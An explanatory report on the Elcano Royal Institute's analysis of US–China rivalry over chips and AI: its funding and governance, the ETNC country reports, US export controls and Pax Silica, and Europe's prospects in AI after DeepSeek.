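# The Elcano Royal Institute on US–China technology rivalry and Europe's position

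## What is the Elcano Royal Institute, and how does it study Europe's place between the US and China?

The Elcano Royal Institute (Real Instituto Elcano) is a Spanish think tank for foreign policy and strategic studies, based in Madrid with an office in Brussels. It is named after Juan Sebastián de Elcano, the navigator who completed the first voyage around the world. Four government ministries and nine companies and other bodies founded it as a private non-profit foundation in November 2001. Its researchers write about subjects including jihadist terrorism, trade with Latin America, and the rivalry between the United States and China. They also study what the contest over chips, artificial intelligence and green technology means for Spain and the European Union.

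Europe has close ties to both sides. The US is its main military ally and largest foreign investor, with 16.8% of the stock of foreign direct investment in the EU in 2022. That figure comes from the European Think-tank Network on China, or ETNC (2025), a group of national institutes that Elcano helps to run. China sells more goods to most European countries than the US does, and the EU's deficit in goods trade with China was about $317 billion in 2023. Both powers have used their economic power against Europeans. China imposed coercive trade measures on Lithuania in 2021 and 2022. US export controls on advanced AI chips have covered some European countries, as Esteban and Otero-Iglesias note in *Quest for Strategic Autonomy?* (2025), and in April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on both allies and rivals.

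Three terms recur in the European debate. *Strategic autonomy* is Europe's ability to act on its own decisions without being constrained by dependence on an outside power. This covers dependence on American weapons and cloud services as much as on Chinese batteries. *De-risking*, the EU's stated policy towards China, means reducing dependence in sensitive areas while keeping other trade and cooperation. *Decoupling* would cut economic and technological ties broadly. The more areas a government calls sensitive, the closer de-risking comes to decoupling in practice, and much of the European argument is about which areas to include.

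De-risking grew out of an earlier description of China as simultaneously a partner, an economic competitor and a systemic rival, which the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service set out in a 2019 paper. The description doesn't rank these roles, so a government can emphasize whichever suits it. Esteban and Otero-Iglesias judge that the balance among them has shifted markedly since then, mainly because China maintained its partnership with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

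### Governance and money

A board of trustees runs the foundation, with King Felipe VI as honorary president. Real Instituto Elcano's latest annual report, *Memoria 2025* (2026), lists the trustees for June 2026. They include the serving ministers of foreign affairs, defence, culture and the economy. Four former prime ministers, two from each of Spain's main parties, are also trustees, as are the governor of the Bank of Spain and senior figures from about 25 companies. The main opposition party proposes one trustee. The institute is private in law, but ministers whose policies its analysts assess sit on its board.

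The Foreign Ministry also lends the institute its Madrid headquarters free of charge, for renewable four-year periods. In December 2024 the government approved a direct grant for running costs, set out in *Real Decreto 1224/2024* (2024) in the official gazette, the BOE. The Elcano Royal Institute's public-funding page lists €220,000 from the Economy Ministry for 2025, the largest ministerial grant that year and about 4% of total income.

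Most of the money comes from companies, as the accounts for 2025 show:

| Source of income, 2025 | Euros | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate trustees | 3,896,614 | 69% |
| Institutional trustees | 754,351 | 13% |
| Research projects | 498,392 | 9% |
| Protector partners (mid-sized corporate donors) | 262,501 | 5% |
| Collaborating partners (smaller corporate donors) | 234,376 | 4% |
| Total | 5,646,234 | 100% |

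The institute classes 77% of its funding as private and 23% as public. It spent €5.92 million in the same year and ran a loss of about €276,000. Its managers say it has fewer resources than its European peers, and they want a budget of €7.5 million to €8 million by 2030.

Several of the corporate funders have a commercial stake in the US–China contest. Amazon and IBM sell cloud computing and AI, Indra and Airbus work in defence, and Telefónica runs telecoms networks, where governments are deciding how much Chinese equipment to allow. Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy build solar plants, and China makes most of the world's panels. Corporate trustees each paid €150,000 to €250,000 a year, according to the funding lists for 2022 to 2024 (Real Instituto Elcano, 2024). Amazon and Google joined during that period, paying €25,000 to €50,000 a year, and Amazon had gained a seat on the board by June 2026.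 The Elcano Royal Institute's *Collaborating Partners* page includes Apple, Netflix and Amazon Web Services among the smaller donors, and no Chinese company appears on that page or in the other lists.

The Elcano Royal Institute's funders have a formal say over its budget and some influence over what it studies, but nothing in the documents cited here gives them a say over what an author concludes. The *Corporate Members’ Programme* offers restricted briefings, private meetings with experts, and ad hoc studies within the institute's lines of work. In its work plan, *Plan de Actuación 2026*, Real Instituto Elcano (2026) credits trustees and partners with helping it pick out topics that deserve special attention. Under the rules in its transparency manual (Real Instituto Elcano, 2021), an organisation that commits money on the board's terms becomes a trustee by right. Every organisation on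 the board also sits on the executive committee, which divides the available funds among the foundation's purposes.

The institute insists on its independence. *Real Instituto Elcano*, a profile on the website of EADI, a European association of development researchers, describes it as independent of both the state and the companies that provide most of its funding, and as "non-partisan –but not neutral". The institute's *Code of Good Governance*, which the board approved in 2015, bars contributions that would compromise its goals or values. Trustees must keep out of decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. Employees must report conflicts and abstain, and must avoid activities that could compromise the institute's political neutrality. An outside auditor checks the accounts every year.

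For employees, the code defines a conflict of interest as a clash between a person's own interest and the institute's. It does not address cases where an analyst writes about cloud policy while Amazon has a seat on the board, a gap that matters for research on technology. The executive committee, where the funders sit, oversees the code.

None of this is evidence of bias, and the funders' interests differ. A telecoms operator or a solar developer gains from cheap Chinese equipment. An American cloud company may gain from limits on its Chinese rivals, but it stands to lose if Europeans buy less from the US. The donor list is useful as a reason to check a recommendation more carefully when it would benefit a funder.

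### Authors and publications

Five names come up most often in the institute's work on chips, AI and Chinese investment. Mario Esteban specialises in East Asian politics, and Miguel Otero Iglesias, a principal researcher at the institute, is a political economist. Enrique Feás has a background in trade economics, Raquel Jorge works on technology policy, and Emilio García García works on semiconductors and digital industry. They sign their own papers and do not always agree. José Juan Ruiz, the institute's president, writes in the annual report that the institute has put diversity ahead of an editorial line, so a claim by one of them does not commit the others or the institute.

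Most of the institute's publications are short. Of the 326 it published in 2025, 51% were ARIs (*Análisis del Real Instituto*, its series of topical analyses) and 39% were commentaries. Policy papers made up 5.5%, and longer reports, working papers and other formats 3%. About a quarter of the publications appeared in English. They mostly argue an expert's opinion using other people's data, and few present original datasets. Ruiz has promised that from 2026 every publication will state where and for what purpose its author used AI.

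The institute's papers draw partly on private working groups of researchers, companies, outside experts and officials. One of the 18 groups deals with the "strategic triangle" of China, the US and Europe. Under the 2026 work plan, it contributes to a study of economic deterrence, which examines what goods or technologies the EU could threaten to withhold and where China or the US could do the same to Europe. The institute also takes part in two EU-funded projects on China. ReConnect China studies links between Europe and China in areas such as semiconductors and electric cars, and the other project arranges exchanges between European and Chinese think tanks. This makes the European Commission another funder whose own policies are at stake.

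### How the ETNC works

The institute does its most systematic work on the subject through the ETNC, which it helped found and coordinates with the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) in Paris and the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin. Another 21 institutes take part, from Finland to Greece, and the members meet twice a year. They choose a theme for each report, and specialists on China then write a chapter on each country and one on the EU as a whole.

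What makes the chapters comparable is a common set of questions. For the 2025 report, every author had to address three:

- What state are the country's relations with the US and China in, and which way are they heading?
- How is the country coping with the growing friction between Washington and Beijing?
- How far might a change of political leadership alter its policy towards either power?

The 2025 volume has 22 national chapters, 21 on EU member states and one on the United Kingdom. One sentence in its introduction mistakenly gives 22 member states plus the UK, but the web edition corrects this. The 2026 volume also covers 21 member states and the UK, with Finland added and Greece dropped. Bulgarian and Norwegian institutes belong to the network, but neither volume has a chapter on Bulgaria or Norway. The editors call the 2025 report the tenth and the 2026 report the twelfth, although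 they are only a year apart.

One strength of this method is that someone who follows Danish or Slovak politics closely can tell a real change of policy from a change of tone and explain why it happened, which trade statistics cannot do. Answering the same questions also keeps each author from writing only about whatever is most striking at home.

But the reports give expert judgements on each country without scores, so readers cannot use them to compare precisely how wary Poland and Portugal are of China, or to measure how far Europe as a whole has moved since 2020. Nobody independently checks whether two authors mean the same thing by "cautious". Some chapters do not come from an institute in the country they cover. In 2025, an analyst at MERICS wrote the chapter on Ireland, and an author at Stanford University wrote the one on Latvia. Peer review is also internal. All twelve reviewers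 named in *Fragmented Europe* (Bartsch and Wessling, 2026) are among the volume's authors.

The 2025 report adds common statistics on trade and investment, which are the part an outsider can most easily check. However, the trade series end in 2023, and the latest year with comparable figures on Chinese investment for every country was 2020.

### What the reports found, from 2020 to 2026

Esteban and Otero Iglesias also led the network's 2020 report on the rivalry, written during Trump's first term. Its main finding was that the EU and its member states were closer to the US than to China, with much deeper security, economic and social ties. Among economic links, China was clearly ahead only in goods imports.

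Esteban and Otero-Iglesias revisited the question in June 2025 and judged that finding still valid despite Trump's return, a view the trade and investment data support. Every country in the survey exported more to the US than to China, and the US was the larger investment partner in each. Among the surveyed countries, China's share of foreign investment was highest in Hungary, at only 5%.

The editors saw that governments had come to trust the US less and were re-engaging with China warily and only in chosen areas. Support for strategic autonomy was growing in most of the countries, though at different speeds and with different ambitions.

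The three parts of that summary are not equally well supported. The distrust is easy to believe, given that Trump had directed coercive measures at European countries and laid claim to Greenland. But the report came out less than five months into his second term, and its trade figures stop before that term began. Its evidence for the distrust is the authors' reading of debates in their capitals.

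Europe's military dependence on the US deepened in the same years that more Europeans came to say they wanted less of it. American suppliers accounted for 97% of Dutch arms imports in 2020–2024, up from 76% in the previous five years, and Denmark, Sweden and Czechia signed defence cooperation agreements with Washington in 2023. Russia's war explains both trends, but the gap between them means that "support for strategic autonomy" in 2025 described an aspiration more than a policy.

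The re-engagement with China is the shakiest of the three. The same introduction describes the prevailing mood across Europe as cautious, partly because governments worried about how Washington would react if they seemed too close to Beijing. Trade was also becoming more lopsided. According to the ETNC, China's share of EU exports fell by 19% between 2018 and 2023, while its share of EU imports rose by 3%. France was the only country in the survey whose trade deficit with China narrowed.

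The 2026 report, which Bernhard Bartsch and Claudia Wessling edited at MERICS, focused more narrowly on China as a technology and innovation power. In their *Executive Summary* (2026), Wessling and Bartsch write that the EU has moved from unconditional openness to de-risking, and that most of its governments take technological dependence on China seriously. But governments differ on the details of carrying out the policy, and companies and universities still follow their own strategies.

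France and Germany are both large economies, but their positions differ greatly. France now bases its policy on sovereignty. It wants Europe to have its own capacity in AI, quantum technology and digital infrastructure, and accepts that this limits what it can do with both China and the US. Germany has more to fear from Chinese competition, which the editors call an existential crisis for its car, machinery and pharmaceutical industries. It also finds de-risking harder, because many German companies and scientists see not working with China as a risk.

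Among the smaller countries, Lithuania has moved from openness to being one of the most alarmed in Europe, and Lithuanian restrictions or Chinese retaliation have affected telecoms, surveillance technology, photonics and green technology. Denmark has restricted Chinese 5G equipment, drones and surveillance technology, but Chinese firms supply much of its electric bus fleet and Chinese batteries are entering its power grid. Hungary has treated China as an economic partner and a source of technology, with little public discussion of risk. Spain also gives priority to cooperation, though it limits Chinese suppliers in sensitive areas, a policy the editors call "selective engagement".

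The unevenness therefore exists within countries as well as between them. Denmark is strict about data but relaxed about buses, which is a defensible reading of de-risking because a government has to decide what counts as sensitive. Czechia's approach is harder to defend on those terms, because investment in Chinese 5G and solar technology continues there despite warnings from its own security agencies. The editors found no debate about the risks in Romania, so it would be too strong to say that all 22 countries have converged on de-risking.

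Wessling and Bartsch sort the countries into four groups using two different criteria, so the groups do not form a scale from wary to friendly. Three are based on how exposed a country is to Chinese technology. The fourth, made up of Hungary, Ireland, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain, is based on their governments putting cooperation first. A country could easily belong in two of the groups.

Positions can also change quickly, so the third of the 2025 questions, on changes of leadership, was a good one. Slovakia turned towards Beijing after Robert Fico's coalition took office in October 2023. Hungary was the clearest case in 2025 of a government that rejected de-risking altogether, but its government changed after the 2026 elections, and Wessling and Bartsch already expect that its China policy may change too.

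## What do export controls on chips mean for Europe?

An export control bans the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a government licence for it. Chips are well suited to such controls because their production is spread across many countries, and a handful of companies dominate some of the steps.

Enrique Feás describes the chip supply chain in a 2023 paper for the Elcano Royal Institute. Firms such as Cadence in the US and Arm in the UK supply design software and ready-made building blocks for chips. Companies such as Nvidia design chips but don't own factories. Foundries, above all TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture the chips under contract, using machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. Other firms, mostly in Asia, test and package them. A few groups, such as Intel and Samsung, design, manufacture, test and package chips themselves.

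Europe's strongest position is in chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Chipmakers use ASML's machines to make roughly 90% of the world's chips, according to *Tech War 2.0* (2025), a brief from the EU's security institute, EUISS. ASML is also the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which the most advanced chips require.

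Feás put the EU's share of chip manufacturing at under 10%. Raquel Jorge-Ricart (2023), in *Policy orientations on EU-China relations in semiconductors*, gives 8% for 2022, down from 25% in 2000, and only 2% of the market among firms that design chips without making them. In 2024 the European Commission forecast that the EU's manufacturing share would be just 11.7% by 2030. The chips Europe makes go mainly into cars and industrial equipment, so it has more at stake in legacy chips, made with older processes, than the talk about AI suggests.

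### Washington's two aims

According to Feás, the US blocks the transfer of technology to stop China catching up and subsidises production at home to widen its own lead. He dates the change in US policy to a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the aim was now "as large of a lead as possible". Until then the US had tried to stay a few generations ahead and had loosened controls as a technology became common. In August 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act had set aside $52.7 billion for the American chip industry, including $39 billion for manufacturing, along with a 25% tax break on investment.

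Export controls on China can leave European firms unaffected, but subsidies compete with them directly, because a company can choose to build its next plant where subsidies are offered. Feás feared that companies would move from Europe to the United States and doubted that the EU's response would be enough. The European Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023, aims to mobilise €43 billion and raise the EU's share of production to 20% by 2030. Much of the money has to come from national budgets, so spending depends on how much debt each government already has. Feás wanted common European financing, though he conceded that money doesn't guarantee success. China had spent heavily since 2015 without becoming a leading chip producer, and neither Intel nor Samsung had caught up with TSMC.

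Later events have supported his doubts about the act. In the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* (January 2026), Darío García de Viedma finds that national policies produced limited collective success and a total of about €80 billion of investment. Germany offered Intel more than €10 billion for a factory that Intel then cancelled. Spain's PERTE Chip programme aimed to invest €12 billion in design, packaging and manufacturing, but talks over a Broadcom plant there broke down in 2025.

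The evidence that companies are moving investment from Europe to America is weaker. Intel announced in July 2025 that it was cancelling its German project and further delaying its plant in Ohio, so its own poor finances are a more likely cause than American subsidies. In *Hacia la Ley de Chips 2.0*, a working paper for another Spanish think tank, Emilio García García (2026) argues that a second chips act will also need changes in other EU instruments, including trade policy.

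### How a US rule reached chips made in Taiwan

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on its Entity List, so anyone sending Huawei goods covered by US export regulations needed a licence. This covered chips shipped from the US, but Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed its own chips and paid foundries abroad, such as TSMC, to make them. The listing did not cover chips that went from Taiwan to China without passing through the US, even though HiSilicon had designed them with American software and the foundry had made them with American machines. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* (2020) identifies this gap.

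The US Commerce Department first tried to close this loophole in May 2020. Its new rule covered chips made abroad with certain American equipment, but only if they used Huawei's designs and were going to Huawei. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies from the same foundries. In August the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, removed the design condition. Its final rule, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), applies the control to a plant's output "no matter from whose design".

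This is the foreign direct product rule as it applies to Huawei. A later summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security sets out two tests, and an item needs a licence only if it meets both:

- **How it was made.** The item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. One major component of the plant, such as a key machine, is enough.
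- **Who it is for.** The seller knows that the item will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders, or will help to develop or produce it, or that Huawei is a party to the deal.

A TSMC chip bound for Huawei met both tests, so TSMC needed US government permission to ship it from Taiwan to China. The bureau denied permission by default, but agreed to consider chips for 4G and older networks case by case. A French or German plant that uses the same American machines also needs permission to supply Huawei.

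Elcano's papers describe the rule loosely. Feás's timeline limits it to advanced chips below 10 nanometres (a rough label for how advanced the manufacturing process is). The rule also covers older chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security refused to exempt when an industry association asked. García de Viedma writes that the rule catches goods made with "even a minimal amount" of US technology, but it actually depends on whether the technology falls into specified categories. A separate rule deals with the share of American content in a product. The distinction hardly matters for leading foundries, since most of them use American machines, but a European supplier has to get it right when working out whether it needs a licence.

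### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US extended its controls from one customer, Huawei, to China as a whole. It aimed to limit China's ability "to both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). The restrictions covered advanced chips, the machines to make them, high-performance computing and supercomputers. Chinese plants could still use American technology to make mature chips, partly because cutting off the supply of those chips could have hurt carmakers everywhere.

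The controls also required American citizens, wherever they worked, to get a licence before helping a Chinese plant make advanced chips. Jorge-Ricart points out that some European chip companies have American managers or shareholders, so their dealings with Chinese partners became harder even where no European law had changed.

One country's export controls are less effective if others sell the same goods. The United States therefore pressed Japan and the Netherlands, the two countries whose machines could replace American ones, and reached an agreement with them in January 2023. The Dutch government had refused ASML a licence to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. In June 2023 it announced that some of the older deep ultraviolet models would need licences as well.

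Jorge-Ricart's paper centres on that decision. It was lawful because EU countries agree on common criteria but each interprets and applies them itself. It also meant that one member state had joined a US policy towards China that affected all the others. She suggests general directions rather than a list of measures. She argues that governments should assess the risks together, and that the EU should use its technology partnerships with the US, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to shape its position on China. She also thinks Latin America and Africa, where China is well established, deserve more attention. She leaves open the harder question of which customers publicly supported European foundries should be free to supply.

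Spain also acted on its own in May 2023, when a ministerial order required export licences for quantum computers and some related advanced electronics that the common EU list did not yet cover. The order does not name China. Under EU law, other member states can apply such a national list to their own exporters, which makes coordination easier, but they are not required to.

### Pax Silica and the moving gap

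In December 2025, the US and a group of partners signed Pax Silica in Washington, a declaration on the supply chain for chips and AI. It is not binding and creates no new policy. García de Viedma reads it as a signal of how the US now intends to use its position.

García de Viedma calls the underlying policy a "moving gap". The US now sells China a chip once a better one is on the way, rather than trying to keep all good chips from it, and the revenue helps pay for the next generation. By the time Chinese firms have mastered the older chip, American firms have moved on. At the start of the Biden administration the intended lead was four to five years, and he now puts it at between six and 18 months.

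His main example is the H200, an Nvidia AI chip. Until December 2025, the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy was the H20, a less powerful chip from the same family. That month the US allowed H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, while Nvidia was already preparing Rubin, which is two generations newer than the H200.

But he also says that the decision was a concession to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company needs foreign revenue because its largest American customers are designing their own chips. The two explanations are compatible, and a single decision isn't enough to tell which applies. The difference matters for the next chip, because a government that follows a doctrine will hold it back until its successor is ready, while one that gives way to a company may release it sooner.

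The policy also depends on China wanting to buy. The Commerce Department began reviewing H200 licences case by case in January 2026, but Chinese customs officials held up the chips, and in late February Nvidia reported that it had not yet earned anything from them. García de Viedma had expected the first H200s in China to go to military uses. He reasoned that Chinese companies could already rent advanced chips in data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, but could not use them there for sensitive or military work, so chips in China would fill that need. The inference is reasonable, but he cites no orders or deliveries to support it, and Chinese internet companies also had strong reasons to want the chips.

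For Europe, the important distinction is between what he calls allies, which help build the supply chain and come first in a shortage, and clients, which can buy chips and services but on Washington's terms. He lists the Netherlands as a full member of the allied group but places the EU as a whole outside it, as a guest at the signing. He argues that the US prefers to deal with European governments one at a time, and that the lack of a joint chip policy makes that easier.

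The EU's position had not improved by the following spring. Fernández (2026) writes in *Tecnología, geopolítica y soberanía* that the EU is unlikely to become a member in the short term. A commentary published by WITA, a Washington trade association, quotes the US official Jacob Helberg on "differences on how to approach cutting-edge technologies", particularly software and AI.

The membership of Pax Silica has changed, and it is unclear whether the Netherlands belongs. *Pax Silica*, an April 2026 paper by Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts from a Hungarian institute, counts the Netherlands among the countries that have not signed. Sweden had joined by May, when the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called it the first European country to do so, according to Wadenstrom's blog post *From Pax Americana to Pax Silica*. Rubio's description is hard to reconcile with García de Viedma's list, which includes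 both the Netherlands and the UK. If the Dutch have not signed, the US lacks the signature of the European country whose machines it most needs, and the Dutch government has more room to bargain than García de Viedma allows.

AthenaLab's *Conscious Dependence* records that Chile signed the declaration in June 2026. García de Viedma had attributed the absence of India and several Southeast Asian countries to their lack of cutting-edge industry. Chile also lacks such industry but has minerals, so membership seems to depend at least as much on what Washington needs as on how advanced a country's industry is. Guest status has done the EU little harm so far, because the declaration gives its members no enforceable rights. The difference between guests and members would matter in a shortage if suppliers served allies first.

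### Has Europe lost?

European equipment makers at first benefited from the American controls. The best evidence comes from a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) examines monthly exports of 32 types of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment between January 2017 and August 2024. It covers the US, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, and four rounds of US controls from June 2020 to November 2023.

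The effect of the controls is hard to separate from that of other events at the time, such as the pandemic chip shortage. Bonnet and colleagues used a triple comparison to do this. For example, they asked whether exports of European lithography machines to China rose more after the controls than exports of the same machines to other countries, and more than exports to China of chip products that the US had not restricted. The first comparison accounts for a worldwide boom in lithography, and the second for a general rise in Chinese demand. The remaining difference is their estimate of the controls' effect.

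American chip exports to China fell by about 22% in the preferred model and by 36% among trade flows that continued. American equipment exports showed no clear change. Equipment exports to China from the other six economies rose by 66%, or about $11.45 billion a year above the level before the controls. The increase was 139% for the EU, 94% for Singapore and 65% for Japan. But exports from Taiwan, whose industry has close ties to American companies, fell by 38% for equipment and 26% for chips.

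The direction of the result is more certain than its size. China was building new chip plants in the same years under its own industrial policy. If those plants needed the kinds of machine that the US had restricted, the estimated effect of the controls would include demand that would have existed anyway. In a stricter version that allows for more of this demand, the coefficient for equipment drops from 0.508 to 0.313. Because the model uses proportional changes, the estimated rise falls from 66% to about 37% (e^0.313 − 1), which is still large.

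Some of the gain may also have been temporary. In 2023, Chinese companies bought machines they would otherwise have bought later, because they expected Dutch and Japanese controls to follow the American ones. The data end too soon to show whether sales then fell, and the trade codes do not separate advanced machines from simpler ones. A later version of the study, *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, May 2026), keeps the main conclusion that controls by one country may redirect supply chains more than they constrain them.

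A forecast from the US is consistent with this. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, models a hypothetical complete break in the chip trade between the US and China and estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, while EU firms would gain $15 billion. Her employer, the think tank ITIF, wants the US to keep controls to a minimum.

The Nexperia dispute showed that European carmakers are vulnerable to chip shortages. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple legacy chips, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 29 September 2025 the US extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, and Wingtech was already listed. The next day the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese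 operations, which package most of its chips. Within weeks, carmakers across Europe were warning that a shortage of these chips, worth a few cents each, could stop production. China eased the ban in November and the Dutch suspended their order. The Dutch also had concerns about how Nexperia's chief executive ran the company, so the American rule explains only part of the dispute.

China's controls on minerals have done similar damage. From August 2023, China required exporters to have a licence to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and fibre optics. It produces 80–95% of the world's gallium and 60% of its germanium. Jorge-Ricart describes the measure as mainly a reaction to US sanctions, but one that could hit Europe equally. In April 2025, after President Trump's tariffs, China added seven rare earths and the magnets made from them to its controls, and by June some European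 makers of car parts had shut production lines. García de Viedma expects some dependence on Chinese refining to last at least a decade, even if other countries build their own plants.

Feás was therefore right that Europe could lose from a contest between two other powers, although the damage has come more visibly from shortages of Chinese supplies than from factories moving to America. ASML and other equipment makers sold more, while carmakers and their suppliers faced the shortages. Bonnet and colleagues measured exports but not the cost of idle factories, so we can't tell from their figures whether Europe as a whole gained.

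Experts surveyed for Institut Montaigne's *The EU Semiconductor Geopolitical Risk Survey*, which looks ahead to 2031, now rank cuts in the supply of materials and other manufacturing inputs as the most severe threat to the EU's chip interests. In April 2026 China combined its export controls and anti-sanctions rules in a single framework. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that a sweeping US law against Chinese chipmakers and their foreign equipment suppliers would almost certainly lead Beijing to use these tools sooner. Europe could then lose equipment sales because of the US law and supplies of materials because of China's response.

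## How do Elcano's authors judge Europe's chances in AI?

Companies buy the advanced chips restricted by Washington mainly to train and run AI models, and Europe builds few such models. Emilio García García (2025), in *DeepSeek y Trump 2.0*, cites Stanford University's count of notable models for 2024: three from Europe, 40 from the US and 15 from China. The Elcano authors who have written about AI agree that Europe is behind. They put different weight on three things that could still give it influence, namely its laws, its money and a cheaper way of building models.

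The case that Europe could influence AI through law looked stronger in April 2024 than it does now. In *La geopolítica de la Inteligencia Artificial Generativa*, Jorge Ricart and Álvarez-Aragonés (2024) reported that European start-ups had received only $1 billion of the $22 billion that venture capitalists had invested in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) since 2019. But they thought the EU could lead the international debate on rights and security through its AI Act and partnerships with countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and the US.

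Two of their assumptions were soon outdated. They attached importance to the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, where the two sides were working out common terms for AI risks. Fifteen months later, García García wrote that the US no longer seemed a reliable ally in AI. They also suggested that small developers of open-source models might strengthen the US and keep Chinese companies from leading, because Chinese companies faced tighter content rules and a greater risk of a government crackdown. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer of open models, shook the American stock market.

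### How much did DeepSeek save?

The hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in 2023 and at first financed it alone, without state money. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model roughly as good as the leading American ones of the time, and soon afterwards R1, which reasons step by step before it answers. When news spread that V3 had cost about $6 million to train, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Many people concluded that the American chip controls had failed and that AI might not need enormous data centres.

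García García accepts that DeepSeek made a real advance in efficiency, but he rejects the second conclusion. His first argument concerns the $6 million. The figure comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

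DeepSeek said openly that this left out earlier research and experiments. It also owned the chips, 2,048 Nvidia H800s. At the prices García García gives, $30,000 to $70,000 each, they would cost $61 million to $143 million. High-Flyer already had another cluster of at least 10,000 older Nvidia chips, worth about $138 million.

The purchase price overstates the cost of a single model because the chips can train other models later. A newcomer would have to spend more than the rental price, since it would also have to pay for failed experiments. About $6 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final training run once the method is known.

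García García then compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3, but gets the length of Llama's training run wrong. He writes that Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for 54 days, or 30.8 million GPU-hours, but that many chips running for 54 days would give only 21.2 million. His total is right, since Meta's figures on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page list 30.84 million GPU-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes the 54 days as a "snapshot period" during which engineers counted interruptions. The whole run was longer, and would have taken about 78 days with all 16,384 chips working. The error doesn't affect his argument, because Llama still needed 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3.

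V3's design could explain most of that difference. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many specialised parts that uses only a few at a time. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but activates only 37 billion for each word or piece of a word. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters every time, about 11 times as many. DeepSeek also used less precise arithmetic where it could, and rewrote low-level software to get around the limits of the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under the export controls. García García says few other companies could simply copy this.

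*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tests whether DeepSeek broke the usual relation between a model's size and the compute needed to train it. Standard formulas predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model like DeepSeek's V3, close to the reported 2.8 million. *The geopolitics of artificial intelligence after DeepSeek* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, likewise concludes that larger models still perform better and that huge sums of money still matter.

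García García's other argument concerns inference, the running of trained models. He writes that R1's method lowered the cost of training but raised the cost of each use. If cheaper AI attracts many more users, the world will need more chips. The large companies were betting on this. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet planned to invest more than $300 billion in 2025, and the Bank of China announced over $137 billion for the AI industry.

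García García also draws on the seating plan of a meeting that Xi Jinping held with business leaders in February 2025. DeepSeek was seated in a corner while Huawei and other manufacturers sat opposite Xi, and he infers that China's leaders did not think clever algorithms were enough. The seating plan is weak evidence for this, and a remark by DeepSeek's chief executive is better. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes him as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

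### García García's programme for Europe

García García wants the EU to work on regulation, alliances and industrial capacity together, and he judges the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 by how well it covers all three.

He doubts that companies will apply the AI Act far beyond Europe, as they did with the EU's data protection law, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Apple and Meta were reluctant to launch AI services in the EU, Trump had cancelled President Biden's order on safe AI, and China was in no hurry to legislate. He also worries about a sudden swing towards deregulation. The Commission had withdrawn a proposed law on liability for AI and hinted that it would simplify the AI Act, while companies were still working out how to comply with it. In his view, legal uncertainty puts off investors as much as the alleged excess of rules. He asks the Commission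 to decide quickly how far it will simplify the Act, and to give its planned help desk enough staff to be useful to small firms.

He would have Europe rely less on the United States as an ally and more on Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and Mexico. He doesn't rule out working with China, though he expects differences over values and security to make that difficult. The EU's AI Office would lead this diplomacy and focus it on joint technical projects, including some with poorer countries.

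He criticises the plan most on industrial capacity. The Commission hoped to mobilise €200 billion, starting from a public fund of €20 billion. He cites experts who think Europe needs at least €420 billion: €120 billion for applications, €200 billion for infrastructure and €100 billion for a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory. The plan also did not specify where the EU's own contribution would come from.

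He uses chips to show what happens when each country spends separately. An American industry association listed incentives of $47 billion in the EU and $39 billion in the US, yet expected $156 billion of investment in the EU between 2024 and 2032 and $646 billion in the US. The comparison is a little unfair, since the American incentive figure leaves out the CHIPS Act's tax break and much of the European money was a target. But the investment gap is too wide to be explained by that alone, and his proposal to give the AI Office a role in coordinating national spending is sensible.

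He also proposes a "digital sovereignty" label for data centres that host critical applications. It could follow a French certificate that sets limits based on share ownership. This could shut American cloud companies out of the most sensitive contracts. Amazon is one of the institute's funders, so at least one recommendation goes against a funder's interest.

García García says little about how the three parts of his programme might conflict. According to the commentary on Pax Silica that WITA published, the AI Act is one reason the EU remains outside, because the arrangement presupposes light rules for the most advanced AI. If that is right, a stricter law denies Europe some access to an alliance, but a looser one weakens its claim to lead on standards.

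### Could Europe catch up cheaply?

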